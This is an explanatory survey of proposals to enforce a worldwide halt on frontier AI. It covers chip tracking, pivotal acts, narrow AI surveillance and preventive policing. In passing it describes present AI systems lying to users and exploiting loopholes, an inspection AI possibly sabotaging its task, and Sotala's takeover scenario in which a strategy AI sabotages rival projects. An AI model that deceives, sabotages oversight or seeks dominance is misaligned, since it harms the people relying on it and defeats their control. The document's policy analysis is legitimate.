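# Enforcing a global halt on frontier AI through AI-enabled surveillance and military superiority

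## What enforcing a halt would involve

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Some researchers and politicians think this work could end in catastrophe and want a worldwide halt on building AI more capable than an agreed limit, though existing systems could stay in use. A halt needs a state or coalition to enforce it by detecting violations and punishing or preventing them. One proposal is for the enforcer to use AI to find forbidden projects anywhere in the world, and superior military force to shut them down. Nobody has tried it. Researchers have measured a few relevant facts, such as how many AI chips exist, and calculated some others from assumptions. Most of the rest is conjecture, argued from general principles or by analogy with nuclear weapons.

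### Why a halt, and why everywhere

Much of the detailed writing on halts comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that openly favours a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), by two of the team's members, lists four dangers: AI that disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals, misuse by terrorists or rogue states, war between great powers over AI, and a permanent authoritarian regime. Barnett and Scher worry most about the first. The team's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), explains why. An AI's behaviour comes from an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, rather than from code that engineers write line by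 line. Nobody can read a system's goals from its weights or write goals into them. Present systems already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. If a company built superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) by these methods, it might not discover the system's goals until too late.

Opinions differ on how likely that is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at top AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The treaty's drafters argue that even a 10% chance is far too high, but they admit that a halt would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and give governments powers that they could abuse.

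Governments are far from agreeing to a halt. In September 2026, American lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The same day, the campaigner Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. In December, Senator Bernie Sanders also asked the Senate to pause advanced AI development (Mint, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor*). But President Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*). United Nations talks have yet to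 start, though the Secretary-General has asked member states to begin discussing a common framework for AI risk (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

If the American bill passed, it would bind only companies under American jurisdiction. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China together, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next country did. These are rough figures from 2025, and they measure only the time to reach today's frontier; nobody knows how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. The incentive to catch up is clearer. According to *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*, an essay in the Berliner Zeitung, a company whose models fall behind loses customers, capital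 and staff to its competitors, and a country that falls behind loses standing. The essay also reports that more than 1,300 employees of the largest AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to develop, with other states, tools that could slow AI development if necessary.

### The five tasks

An enforcing power would have to define what is prohibited, detect violations, identify who is responsible, compel them to stop, and keep doing all this for years.

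People fear what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting the total arithmetic used in training, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). They concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they set the limit low. Because a low limit forbids more harmless work, they exempt specialised uses such as self-driving cars. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because counting arithmetic doesn't measure improvements in those methods.

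*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, divides the search for violations by where the chips are. Inspectors must make sure that declared facilities do nothing forbidden, that newly made chips go only to declared facilities, and that no existing chips stay hidden. The search for hidden chips is meant to find covert projects, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties to a halt. Koopmanschap and Barten think current techniques could manage the declared facilities and the new chips, but expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Their judgement is based on engineers' proposals rather than trials, and it covers technical feasibility but not legal or political obstacles.

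After detecting a forbidden project, an enforcing power would still have to establish who was responsible for it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It assigned 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Yet a separate Epoch effort, which covered just large and visible sites, identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips. Even a complete register of owners would not show who was using the chips, since owners can rent them out. The owner, the tenant running the forbidden training and the government sheltering them could be in three different countries, and the enforcing power would have to decide which to punish and persuade its allies that it had chosen correctly.

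A government can compel domestic companies through its courts, but foreign states are harder to compel. For them, Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, then allow countries to escalate to disrupting the work by unspecified means. Detection alone does little against breakout, in which a state openly abandons the halt and races to build the forbidden system before others can react. A country that kept its AI chips might finish quickly. If the world had dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips for permitted uses and accepts that other countries would have less time to react.

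The enforcing power has to keep this up, perhaps for decades, because the MIRI group expects the underlying safety problems to take that long to solve. Political will can fail in that time. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The enforcing power would be the most tempted to abandon it, because it would have the best view of everyone else's projects and the least to fear from punishment. Enforcing the halt therefore also requires the enforcing power to comply with it.

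### What frontier training needs

Building a frontier model takes specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, skilled people, and good methods, including the data the model learns from.

The chips are designed to do many simple calculations in parallel, and frontier work needs thousands of them. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after a common Nvidia chip released in 2022. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so ten thousand would have cost roughly $300 million. Very few companies can make such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

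Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about ten megawatts. All of that electricity turns into heat, so data centres need cooling equipment that most other buildings lack and that satellites can photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten treat ten megawatts as the threshold for reliable satellite surveillance, which might fail for smaller sites.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of how many people know how to advance frontier AI. The possible range runs from thousands, counting only the technical staff of the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. A group of tens of thousands is small enough to watch, at least in principle. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. The figure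 also assumes that people do the research. AI systems already do a growing share of it, and a copied program is much harder to find than a scientist.

Methods matter because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 3,300 next year and about 40 in five years, for a run of the same length. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, brought roughly two years' worth at once. A halt that restricted research might slow the trend, but the experiments can be small. Scher reports that around half of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 took fewer than eight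 H100-equivalents to develop. But many ideas that work in a small test fail in a large one, so researchers need more chips to be sure an idea works.

Chips are the usual point of control because electricity has many other uses, people have rights and can lie, and methods can be sent by email. Chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, and inspectors can count them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training will let many separate sites act as one. Governments already restrict access to chips as part of ordinary rivalry with other countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to *Xi meets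 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

### Narrow and agentic AI

An enforcing power might use very different kinds of AI. One is narrow AI, which performs a limited kind of task and lacks general ability. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, buys such a system from the company Maxar. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, describes software that identifies aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars in images and delivers the results within hours. Such systems are now ordinary equipment. An agency official quoted in Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA's Commercial Chief Says* said that 85 to 90 percent of contracts under the same programme use some form of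 AI.

Agentic AI pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions with little human direction. The nearest public example from an intelligence service is a CIA report that AI wrote with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The system was agentic if it decided for itself what to look for and which sources to trust, but much less so if it only turned supplied material into prose. Neither Semafor nor The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* explains which it did. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that humans would keep the important decisions. The American and Chinese presidents also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions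 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

An AI system with a narrow scope can have more autonomy than one with a broad scope. A program that only hunts for intruders on a computer network may act for days unsupervised, while a chatbot with wide general knowledge may do nothing until someone types a question.

### The dilemma

An AI capable enough to enforce a halt may be dangerous enough that the halt would prohibit it.

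Whether a state could enforce a halt without building dangerous AI itself depends on two levels of capability. E is the lowest level at which AI could do the work of enforcement, and D is the level at which AI becomes dangerous in itself, where a halt would ideally draw its line. If E is below D, the state could build the tools it needs and stop there. If E is above D, it would have to build the kind of system the halt is meant to prevent. Nobody has measured either level.

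E depends heavily on the job. Existing software can sort satellite images. The most demanding job is gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for one actor to dominate all others, including nuclear powers. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which the United States does this by automating AI research, building superintelligence that turns out to obey its makers, and then shutting down every competing project. They reject the plan as extremely dangerous, since it requires building the superintelligence that a halt is meant to prevent. Less powerful tools pose a milder version of the problem. Scher suggests that AI could screen AI companies' code for forbidden research, but adds that the screening system must resist manipulation and must not itself sabotage the inspection. E may also rise over time. If algorithmic progress lets covert projects shrink, finding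 them will take better tools.

Ranking AI systems on a single scale of capability is a simplification, because a system might read radar images better than any human analyst and still be unable to plan a holiday. People who expect narrow AI to avoid the dilemma are relying on this unevenness.

### Six positions

Writers on the subject have taken six broad positions.

1. No safe AI could enforce a halt, because any system able to carry out a "pivotal act", one that ends the danger for good, would be dangerous itself.
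2. One state could enforce a halt with narrow AI, using it for surveillance and military superiority without ever building a general system.
3. States could enforce a halt by treaty with the means they already have, such as chip tracking, inspectors, spies and sanctions.
4. Rival states will hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, an arrangement its proponents call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).
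5. One coalition should keep developing AI, stay ahead, and use its lead to stop only its rivals.
6. Nobody should impose a halt by force, because the attempt would bring dangers of its own.

Views differ on five questions. Can anyone detect AI development that a capable state wants to hide? How capable, and how free of human direction, would the enforcing AI have to be? Could any degree of superiority make a nuclear-armed country comply? Would the enforcing power itself observe the halt? And would the preparations, which rivals would see, set off the race or the attack that the halt was supposed to prevent?

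## The argument that no safe AI could enforce a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks that any AI able to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would itself be dangerous. If he is right, a state that wants to enforce a halt can't build a safe AI to do it. He debated this online in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful, and put the point more bluntly in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Both works concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across as many subjects as people can, and alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intended. Neither work contains an experiment. Yudkowsky reasons from a theory of intelligence, and some of his premises are predictions about politics.

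### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky starts by saying that, in the best case he can imagine, a few actors will have AGI for between three months and two years before many others get it. He says one of the others will then run it at a level that destroys the world, unless someone has used the interval to prevent this. In his summary of the dialogue, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2022) starts from the same point, that either AGI destroys the world or somebody uses AI to take a "pivotal act" before a careless developer can destroy it.

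Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Preventing every hostile superintelligence qualifies, even if the prevention is temporary, but curing cancer doesn't, because the danger from AI would remain. He lists a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as only a borderline case. He doesn't explain why, but presumably monitoring wouldn't prevent anything unless someone acted on what it found.

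A weak pivotal act is a pivotal act carried out with AI too weak to be dangerous. One contributor to the forum discussion *Is this a weak pivotal act* took the defining feature to be that the act is safe because the AI is weak. A useless system easily meets that condition. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would build him "a very safe rock" if a rock could save the world.

His usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all GPUs, the graphics processors that do most of the world's AI computing, with microscopic machines that an AGI designs to seek them out. He doesn't propose doing this. He thinks it would be a poor plan, because the machines would have to work all over the world without hurting anyone, and aligning an AI well enough to manage that would be needlessly hard. He uses the example to show roughly how much power a pivotal act takes, and calls it a mild overestimate. He believes that every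 sufficiently powerful act is politically unthinkable, so he picks one that he can say he doesn't advocate when people are shocked.

Yudkowsky says he has a different act in mind that is easier to align, but he hasn't described it, so his estimate is hard to check. If that act needs far less capability than burning all GPUs, an AI might do it while still being fairly safe, and only his word "mild" rules this out. Another participant in these debates suggested a gentler act, in which AGI would create fast-running copies of the best human thinkers, who would watch AI projects worldwide and intervene locally. This is much closer to enforcing a halt by surveillance, but it still requires an AGI that can invent a technology nobody has.

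### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his replies to Ngo as his main argument, because he was answering whatever Ngo doubted. The argument, put in order, has five premises.

1. A single uncontrolled AGI could destroy the world, so the act must stop every actor who could build one.
2. The act must last, because a short delay leaves the world facing the same danger later.
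3. The people it stops will resist, and they are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them.
4. Human beings can't overcome that resistance by their own efforts, so the AI has to supply something they couldn't have produced.
5. To supply it, the AI must plan over real-world outcomes, which means searching through possible courses of action for ones that will succeed. This ability is what makes an AI dangerous.

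It follows that no AI could be weak enough to be safe and still strong enough for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky challenges anyone who proposes a weak pivotal act to explain why people aren't already doing it themselves. If people can't do it, the AI must be contributing something beyond human ability, so it isn't weak. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that nobody has named a weak pivotal act because "nothing like that exists". The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes that passage as correct in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, although he thinks it safer for many institutions to end the danger together than for one lab to plan on doing it alone.

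### Stopping everyone, and for how long

The need to stop everyone comes from a forecast of how AGI will spread. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the first actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to, and that weaker actors will follow as chips multiply and methods improve. He says that restraint by all the leading developers would only postpone this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Advocates of a halt want to stop both, so they agree with him on what enforcement would have to achieve. The forecast is open to doubt, and so is the idea that one violation is fatal. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has questioned whether a pivotal act by an aligned AI is the only way to prevent uncontrolled ones. If well-behaved AI systems could contain a badly behaved one, an enforcing power could miss a few covert projects without catastrophe.

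Yudkowsky and a commenter disagreed about how long the effects of a pivotal act must last. The commenter wrote that such an act needs no clever AI, since anyone of average intelligence could think of destroying every chip factory on earth. Yudkowsky answered that this would be big but not pivotal. A generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories or improved their methods until the old chips were enough for AGI, and the world wouldn't obviously be better off. The commenter replied that if AI was going to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten more years would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment.

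That is a good reply, because the value of a delay depends on what people do with it. MIRI's own treaty drafters want a halt because they think decades of research might solve the problem. Yudkowsky's objection works against a single attack that nobody follows up, but less well against a state that stays in place and stops people from rebuilding. He himself counts the GPU example as pivotal because the machines would keep preventing anyone from assembling new clusters of chips, which would suspend AGI until somebody lifted the ban. Another commenter pointed out that chip designers would respond by making processors that the machines didn't recognise, and someone replied that whoever held such power could make further moves.

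So even the most famous pivotal act is a campaign that would last decades and need money, staff and political support. A superhuman planner might help with these, but governments have sustained long campaigns without one.

### Whether the power has to come from the AI

Yudkowsky says that the people who don't want to be stopped are on roughly the same level as those who would stop them. That is true of one AI company trying to stop another, but a government can raid the offices of a company on its own territory and cut off its electricity. Great powers can also put heavy pressure on small states. Rough equality holds mainly between great powers, so the premise is much stronger when the United States faces China than when either faces a start-up.

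Yudkowsky wrote mostly about what a lab could do with an AGI, and treated states as a complication. One commenter asked him whether the nearest government would seize the lab and its AGI as soon as the lab acted. Yudkowsky admitted that, even if somebody solved alignment, there would be a further social problem he didn't know how to solve. He couldn't see the owners of any big AI lab, or their local governments, knowingly going along with a pivotal act, unless perhaps the head of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, made an emergency pact with Singapore. Even so, he found such a pact much easier to imagine than a way of safely aligning the AI. The commenter doubted that Singapore could keep an AGI that larger governments wanted. On either view, the lab would need a state's support as well as a capable AI.

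Ngo and Yudkowsky briefly discussed an idea close to enforcing a halt by surveillance. Ngo suggested that AI might monitor all potential AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was racing in secret. Yudkowsky replied that monitoring strict enough to work was politically impossible, judging by how countries have behaved, and that monitoring they would accept would fail once the know-how spread. He added that the plan depended little on AI, so people could try it now if it were possible, though he asked them not to because it would backfire.

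He asks why nobody is already doing it, but he passes too quickly over the obvious possibility that governments could have done much more than they wanted to. When a commenter argued that any workable plan within human ability would already be under way, the person who had proposed destroying chip factories replied that on this reasoning nobody could ever innovate. The analogy is loose, since inventors can take as long as they like and the world may not have that long, but the objection holds. The absence of a global monitoring system shows that no coalition has both wanted one and managed to build it, but it doesn't show whether the will or the ability was missing.

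If the obstacle to a halt is a lack of will, a smarter AI can help only by changing minds. Ngo suggested producing arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would frighten leaders into holding back progress. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently compelling arguments amount to superhuman manipulation, which he thinks is just about the worst ability to try to align. This seems too sweeping, because a test in which an AI system deceives its operators might frighten a president even if no AI wrote the message.

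When somebody proposed giving the world the capacity to deal with an escaped AGI, or with a nation building one irresponsibly, Yudkowsky called it obviously impossible. But he promised to change how he spoke about pivotal acts if the proposal's supporters succeeded. He suggested they first try the far simpler job of banning gain-of-function research, the experiments that can make germs more dangerous. His objection is a prediction about politics, and political conditions can change. He later came to support a treaty.

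The forum post *Why can’t we buy a pivotal event* asks whether an AI weak enough to be safe could gain its owner enough money or power to get GPUs banned worldwide and have the ban enforced. The owner might make 10 trillion dollars on the stock markets before the markets shut down, or quickly gain enough corporate power. The AI itself would never have to plan the enforcement. The post acknowledges that this approach would obviously harm society, but doubts that it would directly threaten human survival.

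In this proposal, an AI with limited abilities gives its owner great power, a possibility Yudkowsky's argument has to rule out. But this particular scheme is weak. Ten trillion dollars is more than the yearly output of any country except the United States and China. An AI that could take that much from other traders would have to out-think all of them about the real world, so calling it "safely weak" assumes the point in dispute. Governments would probably freeze the winnings, and money alone would not make a nuclear-armed state hand over its chips. The scheme also depends on an intelligence service much smaller than the CIA being able to locate all the relevant hardware, perhaps from public sources. Epoch AI's trouble matching chips to buildings suggests it could not. A better version would start with a government, which already has money and legal authority and mainly wants help finding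 things.

Yudkowsky would still object that this version is frightening. When another writer described a more secure internet with a distributed system for shutting down rogue AI, Yudkowsky asked who would run the resulting world dictatorship and what it would do to countries that refused monitoring. He said he talks about burning GPUs partly to be frank about how scary such plans are. These are serious questions about who would hold power, but they aren't evidence that the power has to come from a dangerous AI.

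### Whether weakness is one scale

Even if a government wants AI to help it find things, Yudkowsky doubts it could get an AI with that one strong ability and no dangerous ones. He argues by analogy that the easiest way to learn to drive red cars is to learn to drive, so a system that drives red cars well will be very close to one that drives blue cars. Similarly, he thinks training an AI hard on difficult problems will tend to produce general methods for getting results, which would also work for manipulating people or seizing power. He claims only that this happens by default. Someone with enough understanding could build a system that drives only red cars, but he doesn't expect anyone to gain that understanding in time.

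Ngo thought people group human abilities together because those abilities evolved together. Our ancestors had to survive and compete for status, so our intelligence comes with ambition, whereas an AI that learns science from data might understand the world very well but have little drive to act on it. He pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some reasoning but lost track of longer tasks. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* adds that AI has already met several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. Yudkowsky saw GPT-3 as a mass of shallow patterns that wouldn't grow into the kind of AI that could save or destroy the world. Agents built since then are better evidence on that question than GPT-3.

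Yet the two men agreed on more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might prove theorems far better than people without pursuing goals in the world. If the proof of one theorem could save everyone, he said, he would switch to that plan at once. He said much the same about a pivotal act made up of "supreme acts of pattern recognition". He had no objection in principle to a very strong and very narrow system, but he didn't believe that one could do enough.

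This matters for surveillance, because only part of the work is pattern recognition. Existing software already sorts satellite images, but finding a hidden data centre also means planning against an opponent who watches how inspectors search and changes tactics. An AI that did this planning on its own, across every country and every method of concealment, would look a lot like the general planner Yudkowsky worries about.

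A government could leave the planning to human analysts and use the AI only to analyze images. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time and moderated the dialogue, anticipated a version of this reply. He argued that the danger lies in the plan rather than in the mind that made it, because any plan that can reliably force a narrow range of outcomes must include ways to overcome obstacles, including people trying to shut it down. He thought the same would be true of a team of humans and AI that kept revising its plans together.

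Soares is probably right that an effective enforcement campaign would resist interference, as armies and police forces do. But Yudkowsky fears a planner whose goals nobody can check and whose abilities nobody can match, and a ministry full of analysts doesn't fit that description. The ministry could still become a tyranny, but people have some experience of resisting those. The argument regains its force if the analysts come to rely on the AI for judgements they can't assess, because the AI would then be doing the planning, even if the analysts were officially in charge.

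### The premise that carries the most weight

Most of the dialogue concerns whether a powerful planner must be dangerous. Yudkowsky's case that it must be is plausible but unproven, and a power that can enforce a halt without such a planner doesn't need to refute it. The argument therefore depends most on the claim that the AI must supply something people lack. Yudkowsky supports that claim mainly with his judgement that governments won't cooperate and his observation that nobody has already succeeded.

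Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky tested the claim. Ngo said he didn't think geopolitics was the best use of their time, and that his strength, and probably Yudkowsky's, was in questions about cognition. The claim looks wrong for companies and small states, which governments can already overpower once they find them. It is most convincing for a nuclear-armed state that refuses to stop, because a government might have the will to enforce a halt against that state but lack the means.

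## The case for one state enforcing a halt with narrow AI

Yudkowsky asked for an AI too weak to be dangerous but strong enough to stop everyone else. Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, thinks most of that strength could come from a government that already has nuclear weapons, spies and money. AI that excels at a few tasks could make that government more powerful than its rivals, and similar AI could then help it police the world. Turchin adapted the idea from an earlier proposal for a much more intelligent AI.

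### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an AGI to keep order on Earth temporarily. He wanted to delay the Singularity, the point at which AI and other technology advance too fast for anyone to foresee the outcome, until people knew how to make it go well. The AGI would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge force of robots. Its programmers would give it a list of goals, such as preventing technologies that threatened its work and abolishing disease and scarcity. They would also build in strong inhibitions against changing those goals, making itself much smarter quickly, or doing things that most people would oppose. Within 200 years, a number he chose for convenience, it would have to hand over control to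 a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel thought people couldn't halt technology themselves. If the United States stopped developing AI, he wrote, China and Russia would treat it as an opportunity. Meanwhile, small groups were becoming able to do more damage with less money and skill, and governments were becoming less able to track them. He didn't want to restrain technology forever, so he looked for a temporary guardian that would be easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to bring about a good Singularity.

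It is doubtful that a safe AI nanny would be easier to build than a safe self-improving AI. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making the nanny safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Goertzel replied to such worries that a system designed around explicit goals has no reason to swap them for others. But he admitted that the job might be harder if the designers had only a weak understanding of how their system worked, as is true of today's developers. He answered "Oops" to the suggestion that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after switching the nanny on, and he had no perfect solution for stating its goals precisely.

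For anyone who wants a halt, the nanny is itself the kind of system they want to forbid.

### Gaining the advantage

*Narrow AI Nanny* (Turchin, 2018) would give the nanny's job to a much less intelligent system. Turchin assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe and that countries are unlikely to agree to stop trying to build one. If so, the world needs an AI that can prevent AGI without being an AGI itself. He suggests a system that solves problems by using enormous amounts of data and other resources rather than general intelligence.

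Turchin expects such a system to come from the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower. A secret agency already has sensors, computers, researchers and money, and it can use published research without sharing its own. He puts the US National Security Agency at about 40,000 staff and a budget of around $10 billion. He thinks only the United States and China have the resources and determination for the whole project, though he gives Russia and Israel a small chance. He also believed that a secret agency would always be ahead of public knowledge. This now looks wrong for AI, since private companies build the strongest known systems. A government could still requisition them, but they are general-purpose AI, which Turchin's plan was supposed to do without.

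Informational dominance is the route to superiority that best fits Turchin's plan. One state would know nearly everything about its rivals, including where they keep their nuclear weapons, while protecting its own secrets. His historical model is the codebreaking of the Second World War, when Alan Turing's "bombe", an electromechanical machine, tested possible settings of the German Enigma cipher much faster than people could. The machine did one narrow job and gave the Allies a view of their enemy's plans. Turchin thinks similar superiority in codebreaking might be enough to win a third world war.

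Turchin's idea about war planning is more speculative. Programs already beat every human at Go, so he suggests that a state might turn nuclear strategy into a formal game and calculate how to win it. The program would need a detailed model of the real world, and he thinks a perfect one is unlikely without AGI. AI might also help engineers produce deadlier missiles and drones more cheaply and in larger numbers. He also mentions cyberattacks, blackmail and new kinds of weapon, and thinks a state would have to combine several of these methods to gain a decisive advantage.

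All this is conjecture. Turchin lists capabilities that would be useful if they existed, but he doesn't model a conflict or estimate how good each would have to be. Whether any of them could neutralise a nuclear arsenal is itself a hard military question.

Turchin says that any decisive advantage would be temporary and might last no more than a year, because competition in AI is fierce and AGI is coming. He gives no calculation for the figure. Within that time, the state would have to subdue its rivals and set up its police, who would then have to preserve its superiority once the original technology no longer guaranteed it. The deadline would put the government under pressure to act before it was sure of its position.

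The leading state might not know that it was ahead. The United States had the only atomic bombs in the mid-1940s, but in 1947, two years before its first test, the Soviet Union hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret. American leaders couldn't be certain how far the Soviet project had got. Turchin concludes that the state must first have better information than its opponents, because it could only judge whether it was superior in anything else if it knew them thoroughly. If neither side can tell which is ahead, he expects that both may hold back. Two such powers might restrain the rest of the world together, though less effectively than one could, because each would be tempted to rush for superintelligence.

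He thinks narrow AI makes an advantage unusually easy to recognise, and again cites Enigma. He says the Allies probably knew they were ahead because the Axis never mentioned similar codebreaking and never moved to harder codes. The history doesn't support him. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the Allies couldn't read those messages until December. Meanwhile German codebreakers were reading much of the British convoy traffic, and neither side realised how well informed the other was.

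### Major and decisive advantages

Turchin's abstract calls the strategic advantage in his title decisive, but he later concedes that most of what he describes is only a "major" advantage. The distinction comes from Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), which concerns what an AI might do to humanity rather than what one state might do to another. Sotala uses "decisive" in the usual sense of enabling world domination, while a major advantage is enough to pose "a catastrophic risk to human society", meaning a risk of serious harm on a global scale and at least ten million deaths.

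The difference matters for enforcement because a state with a major advantage can do terrible damage but can't necessarily make anyone obey. The United States and Russia have probably met Sotala's definition for decades through their nuclear arsenals, yet neither can send inspectors anywhere it likes in the other. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may also require safety from future attacks, which very few of Turchin's routes would provide. He acknowledges that a smaller advantage makes the attempt riskier and possibly more violent.

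Turchin misreads Sotala on one point. Turchin says a decisive advantage requires superintelligence, but Sotala thinks an AI might need only the particular abilities that a takeover requires. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI that also sabotages other people's AI projects, until Google is the dominant power in the world. This slightly supports Turchin's argument, because it suggests that domination doesn't require superintelligence. But Sotala is describing AGI with uneven abilities, and a system that can steer a company to world dominance is hardly narrow.

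### The AI police

Once it had won, the state would turn to surveillance. Turchin's "AI police" would identify people and companies doing forbidden AI research, and the state would install monitoring software in every research centre capable of it to look for early signs of dangerous work. He points to New Orleans, where the police used Palantir software to identify potential criminals from their social network activity and then watched them more closely. In his proposal, the AI police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without gaps in coverage.

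That exception is very large. It would mean getting inside every laboratory and data centre on Earth, including those of governments that employ skilled people to keep intruders out. Turchin is more worried about a blind spot among the people running the system. He wonders whether a decentralised arrangement, in which everyone could see what everyone else was doing, might avoid it.

Only some kinds of advantage would lead naturally to policing. A state with informational dominance could turn the same tools on AI researchers, but a program that won nuclear war games would not help find a hidden laboratory. Turchin says a state with that kind of advantage would have to invent something else quickly. This is another reason to think informational dominance is the only one of his routes well suited to enforcing a halt.

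Turchin and colleagues later described a range of possible AI nannies. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. More capable versions include a large data-driven system, built as an international project, and a net of narrow AIs acting as police. The most capable is Goertzel's superhuman nanny. Turchin and colleagues hope for a level at which the system is clever enough to control research but people can still control it, but they don't say how to find that level.

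Turchin doubts that a state would attempt a takeover for the sake of AI safety. He expects the motives to be nationalistic or sectarian, but he thinks the winners, having just seen what AI could do, would want to control everyone else's AI. That is plausible, though such a government would be protecting its own position and might set quite different rules for its own AI.

### Bostrom's preventive policing

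Turchin says little about what total surveillance would look like, but Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes it in detail. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better governed. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

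Bostrom identifies two gaps in how the world is governed. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Closing the first gap requires preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. Closing the second requires strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the need for policing by imagining that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning physics or confiscating glass wouldn't work for long, and some people would use the bomb even if they knew they would be caught.

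His "high-tech panopticon" would police such a world. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. The AI only has to recognise activities, so it could be narrow. Encrypting messages would offer little protection, because the authorities could watch what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

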